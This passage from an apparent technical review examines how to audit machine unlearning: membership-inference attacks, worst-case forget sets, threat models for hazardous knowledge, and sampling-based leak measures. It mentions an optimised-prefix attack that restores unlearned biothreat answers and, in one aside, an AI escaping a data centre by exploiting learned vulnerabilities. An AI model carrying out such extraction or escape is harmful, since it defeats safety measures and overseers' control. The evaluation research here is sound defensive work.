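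FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of real positives that the rule misses, and δ is a small constant. For example, a rule with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 50% gives an ε of about 2.3 if δ is negligible. The strongest rule determined the photograph's ε, which was infinite if that rule separated the two sets perfectly.

The organisers then turned these values into a single score for forgetting,

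$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} 2^{\,1-n(\varepsilon_s)},$$

where S is the forget set and n(ε) is the number of the bin, counting from 1, that contains ε. Each bin is 0.5 wide, so every further 0.5 of ε halves the points for that photograph. A well-forgotten photograph earns 1 point, and one with an ε of 2.3 earns 1/16. The final score was F multiplied by two ratios that penalised any loss of accuracy on the retained and test photographs.

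Averaging brings back part of the original problem. In a forget set of 400, five completely exposed photographs would lower F by at most 0.0125, the same small fraction as in the TOFU calculation. The organisers considered using the highest ε instead, but decided against it because it seemed too pessimistic and because many methods had similar worst cases, which made them hard to rank. That makes sense for a competition, but an auditor deciding whether to approve one model does not need to rank it against others.

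In their per-example results, Triantafillou and colleagues found that one of the best methods by average score left very few photographs with an ε above 4, while the other leading methods left more. At an ε of 4, an attacker's true positive rate can be about 55 times the false positive rate, so a method with a good average score can still leave some people badly exposed.

They also compared their score with the "accuracy gap", the difference in forget-set accuracy between an unlearned and a retrained model. Several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. However, their tests gave some support to evaluating with less computation, as did the comparison of U-LiRA with a shared rule. The competition saved computation by starting all 512 unlearning runs from one trained model, which underestimated at least one method. The set-ups they tried later, which used more computation,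 all ranked the methods in much the same order, so a tester may not need the one that uses the most.

### Choosing what the model has to forget

A random forget set contains mostly typical examples, which are often easy to remove. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed searching for the worst-case forget set, the set whose influence is hardest for an unlearning method to erase. The lower level of the search trains a model and unlearns a candidate set, and the upper level changes the set to make unlearning harder. Fan, Liu and colleagues applied the search to image classifiers and image generators. A tester can use the resulting set with any measure of forgetting, but an average over the set can still hide its hardest example.

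In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose difficult examples more directly. They ran ordinary LiRA on CIFAR-10 and picked out 600 "vulnerable" pictures, which the attack could easily identify as training data, and 600 "protected" ones, which it could not. They put both kinds in one forget set, with the vulnerable pictures as canaries. The table shows how many forgotten pictures their attack, RULI, identified at an FPR of 1%, compared with results for a random forget set.

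| Unlearning method | Random forget set | Mixed set: protected pictures | Mixed set: vulnerable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 1.6% | 18.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 0.0% | 22.8% |

Each result comes from one training run with a few hundred unseen pictures at most, so an FPR of 1% allows only two or three false positives and small differences mean little. But the gap between protected and vulnerable pictures is large for three of the four methods, and all the pictures in a mixed set went through the same unlearning run. SCRUB and gradient ascent had almost the same accuracy gap on the mixed set (7.5 and 7.75 points), but the attack found more than twice as many vulnerable pictures after gradient ascent.

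For SCRUB and gradient ascent, the vulnerable pictures were harder to remove in the mixed set than on their own. When they were removed on their own, the attack identified 5% of them after SCRUB and 6% after gradient ascent. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging is the cause. Training updates a model on small batches of pictures, so each update averages over both kinds and may be too weak for the pictures that the model has memorised best. They did not test this explanation, and NegGrad+ did not follow the pattern.

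RULI also corrects a possible flaw in U-LiRA. Unlearning changes a model's behaviour on examples that were never in its training data, so an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one even on a picture that neither has seen. An attack that compares unlearned models with retrained ones can mistake this general change for a trace of the picture. Naderloui and colleagues therefore ask two separate questions:

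- To measure privacy, they compare models that unlearned the picture with models that never saw it but did unlearn other pictures.
- To measure how closely unlearning imitates retraining, they compare models that unlearned the picture with models that never saw it and did no unlearning.

The privacy attack and the comparison with retraining can give very different results. After ℓ1-sparse unlearning on the mixed set, an attacker would struggle to learn which pictures the model had forgotten, but the model was still easy to distinguish from one that had never trained on them. The privacy attack was right only 54.4% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 1% it identified 1.4% of the forgotten vulnerable pictures. The comparison with retraining was right 81.1% of the time.

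Most of the improvement over U-LiRA came from the choice of pictures. With SCRUB and random pictures from one class, U-LiRA had a TPR of 1.1% at an FPR of 1%. Switching to the vulnerable pictures raised it to 8.6%, and switching to RULI as well raised it to 11.8%. Using RULI with the random pictures gave only 1.7%. For ℓ1-sparse unlearning, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable pictures. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA, and it was right only 50% to 54% of the time on random pictures from one class. Their comparison may therefore understate how well the original works.

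Averages hid damage to the retained pictures as well. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the four methods scored between 94% and 98% accuracy on the whole retain set. On the vulnerable pictures in that set, accuracy ranged from 45% for ℓ1-sparse unlearning to 81% for NegGrad+, while a retrained model scored 96%. These pictures are unusual, and the model can classify many of them only by memorising them, so accuracy on them will fall first when a method weakens memorisation in general.

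RULI needs far fewer models than U-LiRA. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 target pictures with RULI takes about 36 times as much compute as training one shadow model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA. They also used RULI on two small language models that had to forget particular seven-token sequences, and it identified up to 54% of the sequences at an FPR of 1%. They think such tests may be impractical for the largest language models because each shadow model would take so much compute to train.

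### Which requests can a method fulfil?

A method that works on one forget set may fail on another. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures "coverage", the share of possible removal requests that a method can fulfil. A small network learns a list of colour–shape pairs, such as red circle and blue triangle, and assigns each a probability. Each request is to forget one pair, and the list is short enough to test every such request. After unlearning, the tester draws samples from the model and flags a pair as deleted if it appears too rarely.

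A pair counts as covered if the tester flags it in at least 90% of trials when the request was to delete it, and in no more than 5% of trials when the request was to delete any one of the other pairs. The second condition detects damage to retained pairs. For example, if forgetting the red circle also makes the red triangle rare, the tester will wrongly flag the red triangle.

| Method | 16 pairs | 64 pairs | 256 pairs |
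|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the pair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO with training on retained pairs | 97.9% | 21.4% | 2.5% |
| NPO preserving retained probabilities | 89.6% | 29.2% | 3.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 60.4% | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of a forgotten item relative to its probability in the original model. With the default budget of 80 training updates, the best approximate method, which differed at each size, succeeded on 97.9% of requests at 16 pairs, 29.2% at 64 and 16.5% at 256. Results also varied between training seeds, with a standard deviation of 31 points for NegGrad+ at 16 pairs.

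At 256 pairs, NegGrad+ suppressed the requested pair in almost every trial, so its failures came from damage to retained pairs. Gradient ascent, the extreme case, removed every requested pair but damaged the others so badly that it covered none. The damage fell mostly on similar items. For two of the methods after 60 updates, pairs that shared a colour or shape with the item in question made up 12% of the alternatives but more than three-quarters of the false alarms.

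Luo and colleagues conclude that coverage gaps come mainly from poor retention. That fits the methods that removed the requested pair, but 13 of the 18 approximate methods did not remove it. For each of these 13, the tester flagged the requested pair in fewer than 27% of trials on average at 256 pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retained pairs, for instance, left 58% of the requested pair's probability in place.

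Longer training helped. Of 28 configurations tested across different budgets, five covered all 256 pairs, each after 800 updates. But retraining from scratch, which these configurations were meant to replace, also took 800 updates.

The fall in coverage to 16.5% reflects the detection rule as well as the unlearning methods. When a pair was flagged only if it never appeared, and each trial used 1,530 samples instead of 1,020, NegGrad+ and the two NPO variants covered between 97.8% and 99.6% of the 256 pairs after the same 80 updates. They still distorted the probabilities of the retained pairs far more than retraining did. The task is also much simpler than removing knowledge from a language model.

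Some tests missed even exact removal. Luo and colleagues tested models that had been retrained without a particular pair of colour and shape. When they counted colours and shapes separately, they could not reliably detect the deletion of any pair, but counting whole pairs in the same samples detected every deletion. The separate counts did not record which colour went with which shape.

Partial removal can also mislead a tester, as when a developer asks for two items to be removed and only one is. With 16 pairs to choose from, there are 120 possible two-item requests. For each request, Luo and colleagues looked for a score that equals 100% when both requested items are gone and stays below 25% for any other deletion. Such a score existed for all 120 requests when the other deletions involved neither requested item, but for none when they included deletions of just one of the two. Even the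 best score then reached 43% with only one requested item gone. A tester who wants to confirm complete removal therefore has to include partly cleaned models in the comparison.

They also prove a limit on how far a tester can condense the evidence. Suppose the tester reduces each model's behaviour to d numbers and calculates a weighted sum of them for each of n items, to show whether that item is gone. Let ρ be the largest response to the deletion of a different item, as a share of the response to the deletion of the right one. Then

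$$d \ge \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}.$$

For 256 items and a ρ of 10%, the tester needs at least 73 numbers. With only one number, ρ cannot be below 100%, so for at least one item, the tester would see an equally strong response if a different item had been removed.

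## How far does the privacy argument apply to dangerous knowledge?

Most of the evidence against relying on averages comes from privacy research or from harmless stand-ins for dangerous facts. Carried over to dangerous knowledge, it supports an argument with three premises:

1. Leaving even one item intact can be a serious failure, however well the developer removed the rest.
2. Removal methods sometimes leave a few items intact while removing most of the others.
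3. An average over many items hardly changes when a few of them stay intact.

If all three hold, a model can pass an audit based on an average and still have failed in a way that matters.

The premise about averages is arithmetic, so it holds for any subject. Experiments with photographs, planted text and invented biographies provide good support for the premise that removal is uneven. There is less evidence of this for hazardous knowledge, and it comes mainly from Lang and colleagues' study of cyberattacks. The premise that one intact item can be a serious failure is the hardest to apply to dangerous knowledge, because it has a basis in privacy that it usually lacks there.

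### Why one breach counts in privacy

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives each person an individual right to have their personal data erased, though Bogen and colleagues note that there are exceptions. If a company honours 999 requests and mishandles the next, its success rate doesn't help the person whose data remain. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* calls privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer has to remove specific, identifiable data rather than a broad ability.

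Nobody has a claim over a dangerous fact comparable to a person's claim over their private information. A dangerous fact matters because it can help someone do harm, and how much harm depends on what else that person knows and has. A few items are so dangerous that they come close to the privacy case. Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data that a developer might remove for its own sake. More often, they argue, the danger comes from combining information that is harmless or has legitimate uses. Whether it is a serious failure for one item to remain after removal therefore depends on how the items combine.

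### Ten steps or ten routes

Suppose a harmful project involves ten items of knowledge, and each survives removal with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. If the project requires all ten, the chance that the model can still supply them is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about one in ten trillion. If each item is instead a separate route to the same result, so that any one will do, the chance that at least one survives is

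$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The average score would be the same in both cases. The developer has removed 95% of the items on average, so the expected score on a four-choice test of such items would be 28.75%.

Real projects often mix the two structures. If a project has ten necessary steps and ten ways to do each, the chance that every step has at least one surviving method is 0.40 to the tenth power, or about one in 9,000. That is small, but a billion times the chance for the simple chain.

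These figures depend heavily on assuming independence, which fails when a developer's forget corpus leaves out a whole topic. In the extreme case, all ten survive 5% of the time and all disappear the rest of the time. The chance of a usable model is then 5% for both structures, which is much higher than under independence for the chain and lower for the alternative routes.

An average can also exaggerate the danger when a project depends on a chain of steps, because which steps the model has lost matters more than how many. A model that keeps nine of the ten steps will score very well on a test of all ten, but nobody can use it to complete the project if the missing step is unavailable elsewhere.

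### What published threat models look like

Published threat models mostly describe attacks as chains of steps. Li and colleagues drew up three before writing the WMDP questions. Their biological model starts with planning, goes through a repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. The chemical model runs from obtaining materials to deployment, and the attacker has to avoid detection by the authorities at every stage. The cyber model goes from gathering information about a target to finding a weakness, exploiting it and keeping control.

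Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out the structure more formally. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, as sets of tactics taken from MITRE ATT&CK. An attack succeeds only if the attacker succeeds at every tactic. Some tactics consist of several techniques, which combine by one of three rules:

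- AND: the attacker has to succeed at all the techniques.
- OR: any one technique is enough, and the attacker can try them all.
- CHOICE: any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

Their probabilities describe whether an attacker succeeds, but the same rules can also describe whether a model has kept some knowledge. If ten techniques each have a 5% chance of surviving, OR gives the 40% calculated above. CHOICE gives 40% only if the attacker can tell which technique the model has right. An attacker who has to pick blindly has a 5% chance.

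Murray and colleagues acknowledge that requiring every tactic to succeed is a simplification, since it ignores partial success and tactics that help an attack but aren't essential. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models criminal attacks on large companies and makes the probability of each step conditional on completing the earlier ones, so it doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

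Each attack is a chain, but an attacker can usually choose among several. Someone who wants money can try phishing, ransomware or stolen data, and someone planning a biological attack can consider more than one agent. Breaking one chain leaves the others in place. Li and colleagues criticised earlier private evaluations for testing only a few specific pathways, which couldn't establish safety across the rest.

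In the largest experiment on a chain of biological tasks, far more people succeeded at one step than at all the core steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. But 5.2% of the people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

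Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. There were signs of a modest benefit, since more people in the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models are also well over a year old. The trial still shows that a model can do well on biology benchmarks without enabling most novices to finish a long procedure.

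### When a missing step comes from elsewhere

The tiny probability for the ten-step chain applies to a user who depends on the model for every step. Someone who already has some of the steps needs the model only for the rest.

| Steps the user still needs from the model | Chance that all of them survive |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

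A single item left intact completes the project for a user who lacks only that step. Bogen and colleagues describe a person who has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source but lacks one detail, perhaps a single chemical reaction that is harmless in itself. An auditor who considered only complete beginners would not see why that reaction mattered.

Other people can also supply the hardest step. Li and colleagues say that finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it can take skilled people years. Once someone packages that code in a widely used tool, people with much less skill can use it. The knowledge needed for the remaining steps then becomes more important, even though the model has not changed.

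A user may also put the missing information into the prompt, where filtered models can use it. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it without the model, so the model probably adds little. Auditors therefore most need to check the items that a likely user would struggle to get elsewhere. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* adds that a capable model may work out missing information for itself, and that this will probably happen more as models improve.

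### Capabilities rebuilt from permitted knowledge

Testing every item in the forget set can still miss a capability. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course teaches enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, yet removing all of high-school chemistry would be excessive. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* distinguishes knowledge, which is often local, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. For instance, a model might reconstruct a software exploit from basic programming concepts. The paper argues that this can happen but does not measure how often.

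Bogen and colleagues describe a similar privacy problem, in which a model that was never trained on a person's records infers their health from data about similar people and details in the prompt. If someone complains that a company trained on their records without consent, deleting the records may settle the complaint even if the model can still infer their health. A safety auditor can't accept that result, because a dangerous procedure does the same harm whether the model reproduces it from training data or derives it from other information. The auditor therefore has to test the listed items and also set tasks that require the model to combine the information it retains.

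### Filtered models as references

A retrained reference model is expensive, and Bogen and colleagues say the cost is often prohibitive for today's largest models. It is also hard to decide what to leave out of its training data. A developer can at least try to list one person's records, but a model's general understanding of how to make a toxic molecule doesn't come from any clear set of documents.

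Models trained on filtered data can sometimes serve as the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues published filtered models and an unfiltered one with the same design and amount of training, and they suggest using these models to study unlearning. An auditor could unlearn biothreat knowledge from the unfiltered model, then compare it with a filtered model question by question. A correct answer from the unlearned model is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning if the filtered model also answers correctly, and stronger evidence if it doesn't.

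Such a baseline is valuable because guessing can score far above 25% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. To reduce this problem, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

Auditors can also use a filtered model to tell when further training has raised a score without restoring knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biothreats, and the models' scores often rose. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions. If the same thing happened to an unlearned model, an auditor without a filtered model for comparison might conclude that the true facts had come back.

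Filtered models are imperfect references, however. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text rather than too little, so their models may lack harmless knowledge that helps with some questions. An unlearned model that kept this knowledge would then wrongly seem to have kept dangerous items. If the filter instead missed a document, the filtered model may have learned a dangerous fact from it, and the comparison would not reveal that the unlearned model had kept the same fact.

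These models are also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. Tests on them can't show what a much stronger model would infer without training on the dangerous text. To find out, the developer of such a model would have to train a filtered version of it.

### Which errors cost more

The privacy attacker that Carlini and colleagues considered can ignore doubtful cases but must keep false positives very rare. For a safety auditor, missing dangerous knowledge that remains in the model is worse than a false alarm, which leads to extra testing or to extra unlearning that may damage harmless knowledge.

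Take an audit of 1,000 items, 20 of which are intact, and two tests with invented error rates:

| | Strict test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 50% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Intact items found | 10 | 19 |
| Intact items missed | 10 | 1 |
| Absent items wrongly flagged | about 1 | 98 |

A privacy attacker would prefer the strict test, because about ten of its eleven flags are right. But the strict test would miss half of the intact items, so an auditor would do better to start with the sensitive test and then examine its 117 flagged items more closely, even though five out of six of those flags are wrong.

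Whether a tester should worry about misses depends on whether they want to exploit a leak or rule one out. This is not exactly the division between privacy and safety, since a company that has to show a regulator that it deleted someone's data should also worry about misses.

Auditors can make a test too sensitive, because a powerful enough attack can supply the correct answers itself. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that adds 100 optimised tokens to the start of every question and had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. They estimate that storing that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. To show that a prefix can supply answers, they trained a small model on the test questions and optimised a prefix on it. The same prefix raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not had the extra training, from 39.9%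 to 53.8%.

### Can the user recognise a right answer?

An intact item helps only a user who acts on it, and a beginner may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, G the gain from acting on a right answer, and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

$$qG > (1-q)C.$$

If one answer in ten is right, acting on an answer is worthwhile only if the gain from a right one is more than nine times the loss from a wrong one. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* applies similar reasoning to an AI trying to hack its way out of a data centre. If 90% of the software vulnerabilities it has learned about are fake, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught, the real ones are of little use to it.

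Hong and colleagues saw something similar with human novices. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. The researchers suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

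Uncertainty offers much less protection when answers are easy to check. If a task has ten steps, each with ten candidate answers and only one right, a user who can check each step separately needs at most 100 trials, while one who can check only the finished result may need ten billion. Cyberattacks are often closer to the first case, because an attacker can try a program on a copy of the target and quickly see whether it works. Laboratory feedback tends to be slower and more expensive. Participants in the trial could still get DNA sequencing results within 24 hours, but few completed the core tasks.

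The way a model fails may also help the user. When Li and colleagues attacked their unlearned Yi-34B, it produced only gibberish. If a model produces gibberish about everything it has lost and fluent text about what it has kept, the user can tell which items are intact. If it gives plausible guesses about lost items instead, the user can't tell them apart this way, but could still ask many times and compare the answers with an outside source.

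Experts need less help recognising a correct answer. Someone who understands nine steps of a procedure can often judge whether an answer about the tenth makes sense, so the person missing only one step may also be the best able to recognise it.

### What averages are good for

A moderate change in average competence can have a large effect over a long chain of steps. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned, on paper, the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon. The trial compared help from an early version of Beam with help from another model, Kimi K3. The scoring rubric lists 14 elements that a plan should contain to succeed in a laboratory.

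Suppose a novice with a model's help has a 95% chance of getting each of the 14 elements right, independently of the others. The novice then gets all 14 right 49% of the time. If the chance for each element falls to 80%, that figure falls to 4%. A drop of 15 points in average performance makes a complete plan about eleven times less likely, even if the model has not entirely lost any one element. Nobody in the trial carried out a plan, so a complete one might still have failed in practice.

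Some of the help that worries biosecurity researchers also doesn't depend on any single fact. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes language models as particularly strong at troubleshooting virology experiments and designing cloning workflows, and says that both could ease bottlenecks for novices. A model can lack many specific facts and still be good at finding out why an experiment failed. A score over many varied problems measures that skill better than any single question.

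Murray and colleagues also work from general ability. They asked experts how the risk from an attack would change as models solved harder tasks on two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking exercises and one of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rejected most other cyber benchmarks, often because multiple-choice questions were too unrealistic. But they represent a model's ability by the hardest task it can solve rather than by its mean score, so their approach supports measuring broad competence more than it supports averaging.

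WMDP questions are proxies for hazardous knowledge. Scores on them matched scores on the more sensitive questions that Li and colleagues withheld, but one correct answer does not amount to a step in building a weapon. It may show that unlearning failed on that question, and the auditor still has to ask what someone could do with the fact.

### Which audits need evidence about single items?

Averages are usually enough for comparing unlearning methods. They can also support a claim that a model gives beginners less help with a long project, if the auditor scores each step separately and finds no cluster of surviving knowledge.

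An auditor needs evidence about individual items when one item could do serious harm by itself, when any one of several would serve the same purpose, or when likely users already have the other steps. The last condition makes experts a greater concern than beginners. For a long biological procedure, testing every fact equally closely would waste effort, so the auditor should concentrate on the steps that are hardest to get elsewhere and add tasks that test whether the model can rebuild them. In cybersecurity, attackers have many alternatives and can often check an answer quickly, so the auditor should test more items separately. A developer who claims that a model has lost a particular fact needs evidence about that fact, whatever the average score.

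## Does one wrong answer show that an item is gone?

The simplest way to test for a single fact is to ask the model about it. A wrong answer shows that the model did not give the fact this time. It might still give the fact on another try, depending on the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Most unlearning tests don't measure these probabilities because they use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so repeating the question produces the same answer.

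### How the removed answer can come second

Suppose a model is said to have forgotten a person's three-token name. It starts its answer with "The" 40% of the time and with the first token of the name 35% of the time. After "The", the likeliest next two tokens have probabilities of 30% each. After the first token of the name, the remaining two tokens of the name have probabilities of 95% each. Greedy decoding picks the likeliest token at each step, so it starts with "The" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 3.6%. The full name has a probability of 0.35 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 32%. An auditor who relies on greedy decoding will never see the name, although a user whose software samples will see it about one time in three.

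Research on memorised text has found the same thing in real models. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a training passage that greedy decoding failed to reproduce because one token ranked second and the output diverged from there. The paper proposes counting a passage as extractable if n samples have at least a chosen probability of reproducing it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that greedy decoding can produce sequences that are improbable as a whole, and says the probabilistic measure should produce fewer false negatives. A probability also lets a tester compare risk across passages, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out, whereas greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no.

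Reisizadeh and colleagues traced one such leak token by token in a model that had unlearned some BBC news articles. The correct answer was £45.50, the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the model gave the "4" a probability of about 18%. Once it had produced the first digits, the later tokens had probabilities of 64% to 86%. These averages come from only two leaking answers among 500 samples, but they show that the rest of an answer can be likely once the model has produced an unlikely first digit.

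A wrong greedy answer proves only that the exact wording of the removed answer has a probability of at most 50%, because at some point in that wording another token was at least as probable as the correct one. The model may still express the same fact in other words.

How often a leak appears also depends on two settings. Temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If a token's original probability is p, sampling at temperature T uses

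$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where the sum covers all possible tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a set level, and drops the rest. In the invented example, a top-p of 0.2 leaves only "The", because 40% already exceeds that level, so the software behaves as if it were greedy. A temperature of 0.2 with no top-p limit keeps both openings, at roughly 66% and 34% if all other tokens are much rarer, and the name still leaks about a third of the time.

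On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that with a top-p of 0.2, leakage hardly grew as they drew more samples, even at a temperature of 1. With no top-p limit, leakage grew with more samples even at a temperature of 0.2. An auditor who samples with a strict top-p setting may therefore learn little more than greedy decoding would show, while anyone who has downloaded the model can choose their own settings.

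### What sampling found after greedy decoding found nothing

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued for testing many outputs per question. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have succeeded. With sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

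A small sample can push the upper bound above 10% without a single leak, but Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per question by default and used 99% confidence. With that many answers, the bound passes 10% only after about 80 leaks, so the model must have given the keyword in roughly 8% of its answers or more. They also used a top-p of 0.9, which removes the least likely tokens, so unrestricted sampling might have found other leaks. They did not compare the model with one that was not trained on the books, which would have shown whether any keywords were easy to guess.

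Some measures of leakage are graded instead of yes-or-no, such as the share of words an answer has in common with the correct one. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an answer scores above a level x:

$$\Pr(X > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Here X is the score of a new answer, F_n(x) is the share of the n sampled answers that scored x or less, and α is the chance of error the auditor accepts. This bound holds for any distribution of scores but is loose. With 1,024 samples and an α of 1%, it can't fall below 4.7%, even if no sampled answer scores above x. For a yes-or-no measure, the exact bound in the same situation is 0.45%.

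Averaging over samples again hides the worst answers. On TOFU, Scholten and colleagues found that the mean score over many samples matched the greedy score for two unlearning methods, although individual answers varied widely. They therefore suggest using the mean plus twice the standard deviation as a quick measure during development. They also propose training the model to give less varied answers to forbidden questions. This makes rare leaks less likely, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer may still hold the right one in its weights.

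### The most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues' measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. An auditor could draw k answers and take the highest score, but the result would depend heavily on luck. They draw a larger number n, usually 200, and calculate the average result over every possible set of k answers from those n. If each answer either leaks or does not, and c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

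$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets that contain no leak. If 2 of 200 answers leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak in 64 answers (k = 64) is 54%, while a single batch of 64 would give either 0% or 100%. Across 25 repeats of the whole procedure on TOFU with different random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.7 percentage points. Producing 200 answers to each of TOFU's 400 forget-set questions took ten minutes on one graphics processor, and scoring them took half an hour.

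The table shows some of the TOFU results for a small Llama model, sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. A second language model classified each answer by whether it implied the correct one.

| Model | 1 answer | 64 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 84.4% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 56.5% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 69.2% | 74.5% |
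| NPO with reduced variety | 24.6% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 49.6% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 48.0% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 2.9% | 4.1% |

BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as two linked problems, LoUK trains only a small number of weights, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. NPO with reduced variety uses the kind of training Scholten and colleagues proposed, but it did not help here.

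The retrained model never saw the facts, yet it gave at least one right answer in 128 for 62% of the questions, presumably because some answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess. This complicates Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. NPO exceeded the retrained model's rate by about 12 points, which is good evidence that some knowledge survived. BLUR-NPO and LoUK stayed below that rate, but only a question-by-question comparison could show whether they removed every fact.

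The order of the methods also changed with the number of answers. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single answer but more often in 128. A likely reason is that its leaks were spread thinly over many questions, each with a small probability that adds up over repeated tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise the growth of leakage with a curve,

$$L_k = 1 - (1 - L_1)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

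in which L_k is leak@k and a larger γ means faster growth. For LoUK, the fitted curve predicts 52% at 128 answers, eight points below the measured value, so it would be risky to extend such a curve to thousands of answers.

The average leak rate per answer hides nearly all of the change in individual questions between greedy decoding and sampling. For the model unlearned with NPO, 19.0% of answers leaked under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling. The average barely moved because two opposite shifts almost cancelled out. Under sampling, questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of answers, while questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

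RULE samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds any that leak the removed information to the forget set. The resulting model scores far below the retrained model, so it gives fewer right answers than ignorance alone would explain. RULE also trained the model on the same TOFU questions used in the test. Paul and colleagues' experiments with scientific claims showed that forgetting on one set of questions may not carry over to other questions about the same facts.

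Repeated sampling is a poor fit for four-choice questions because a model that picks letters at random has a 90% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight tries. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled letters from a model unlearned with RMU on WMDP-Bio, its leak@k rose with the number of samples, k, as it would for a guesser. A model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% at every k because it had stopped choosing among the answers. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose that more than 90% of the time.

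They therefore also removed the answer options and had another language model grade the written answers. The RMU model again leaked more as they drew more answers, while the NPO model wrote gibberish. Written answers can also show knowledge that a multiple-choice letter misses. In one case the RMU model chose the wrong option but gave part of the correct answer in its explanation. Other work has since used Leak@k, including *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which uses 200 samples and a k of 64.

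### What no leaks in n samples proves

Suppose an auditor asks a question n times and sees no leak. If each answer leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound also limits the chance that a user who asks the same question 64 times will see at least one leak.

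| Answers without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Upper bound on the chance of a leak in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | nearly 100% |
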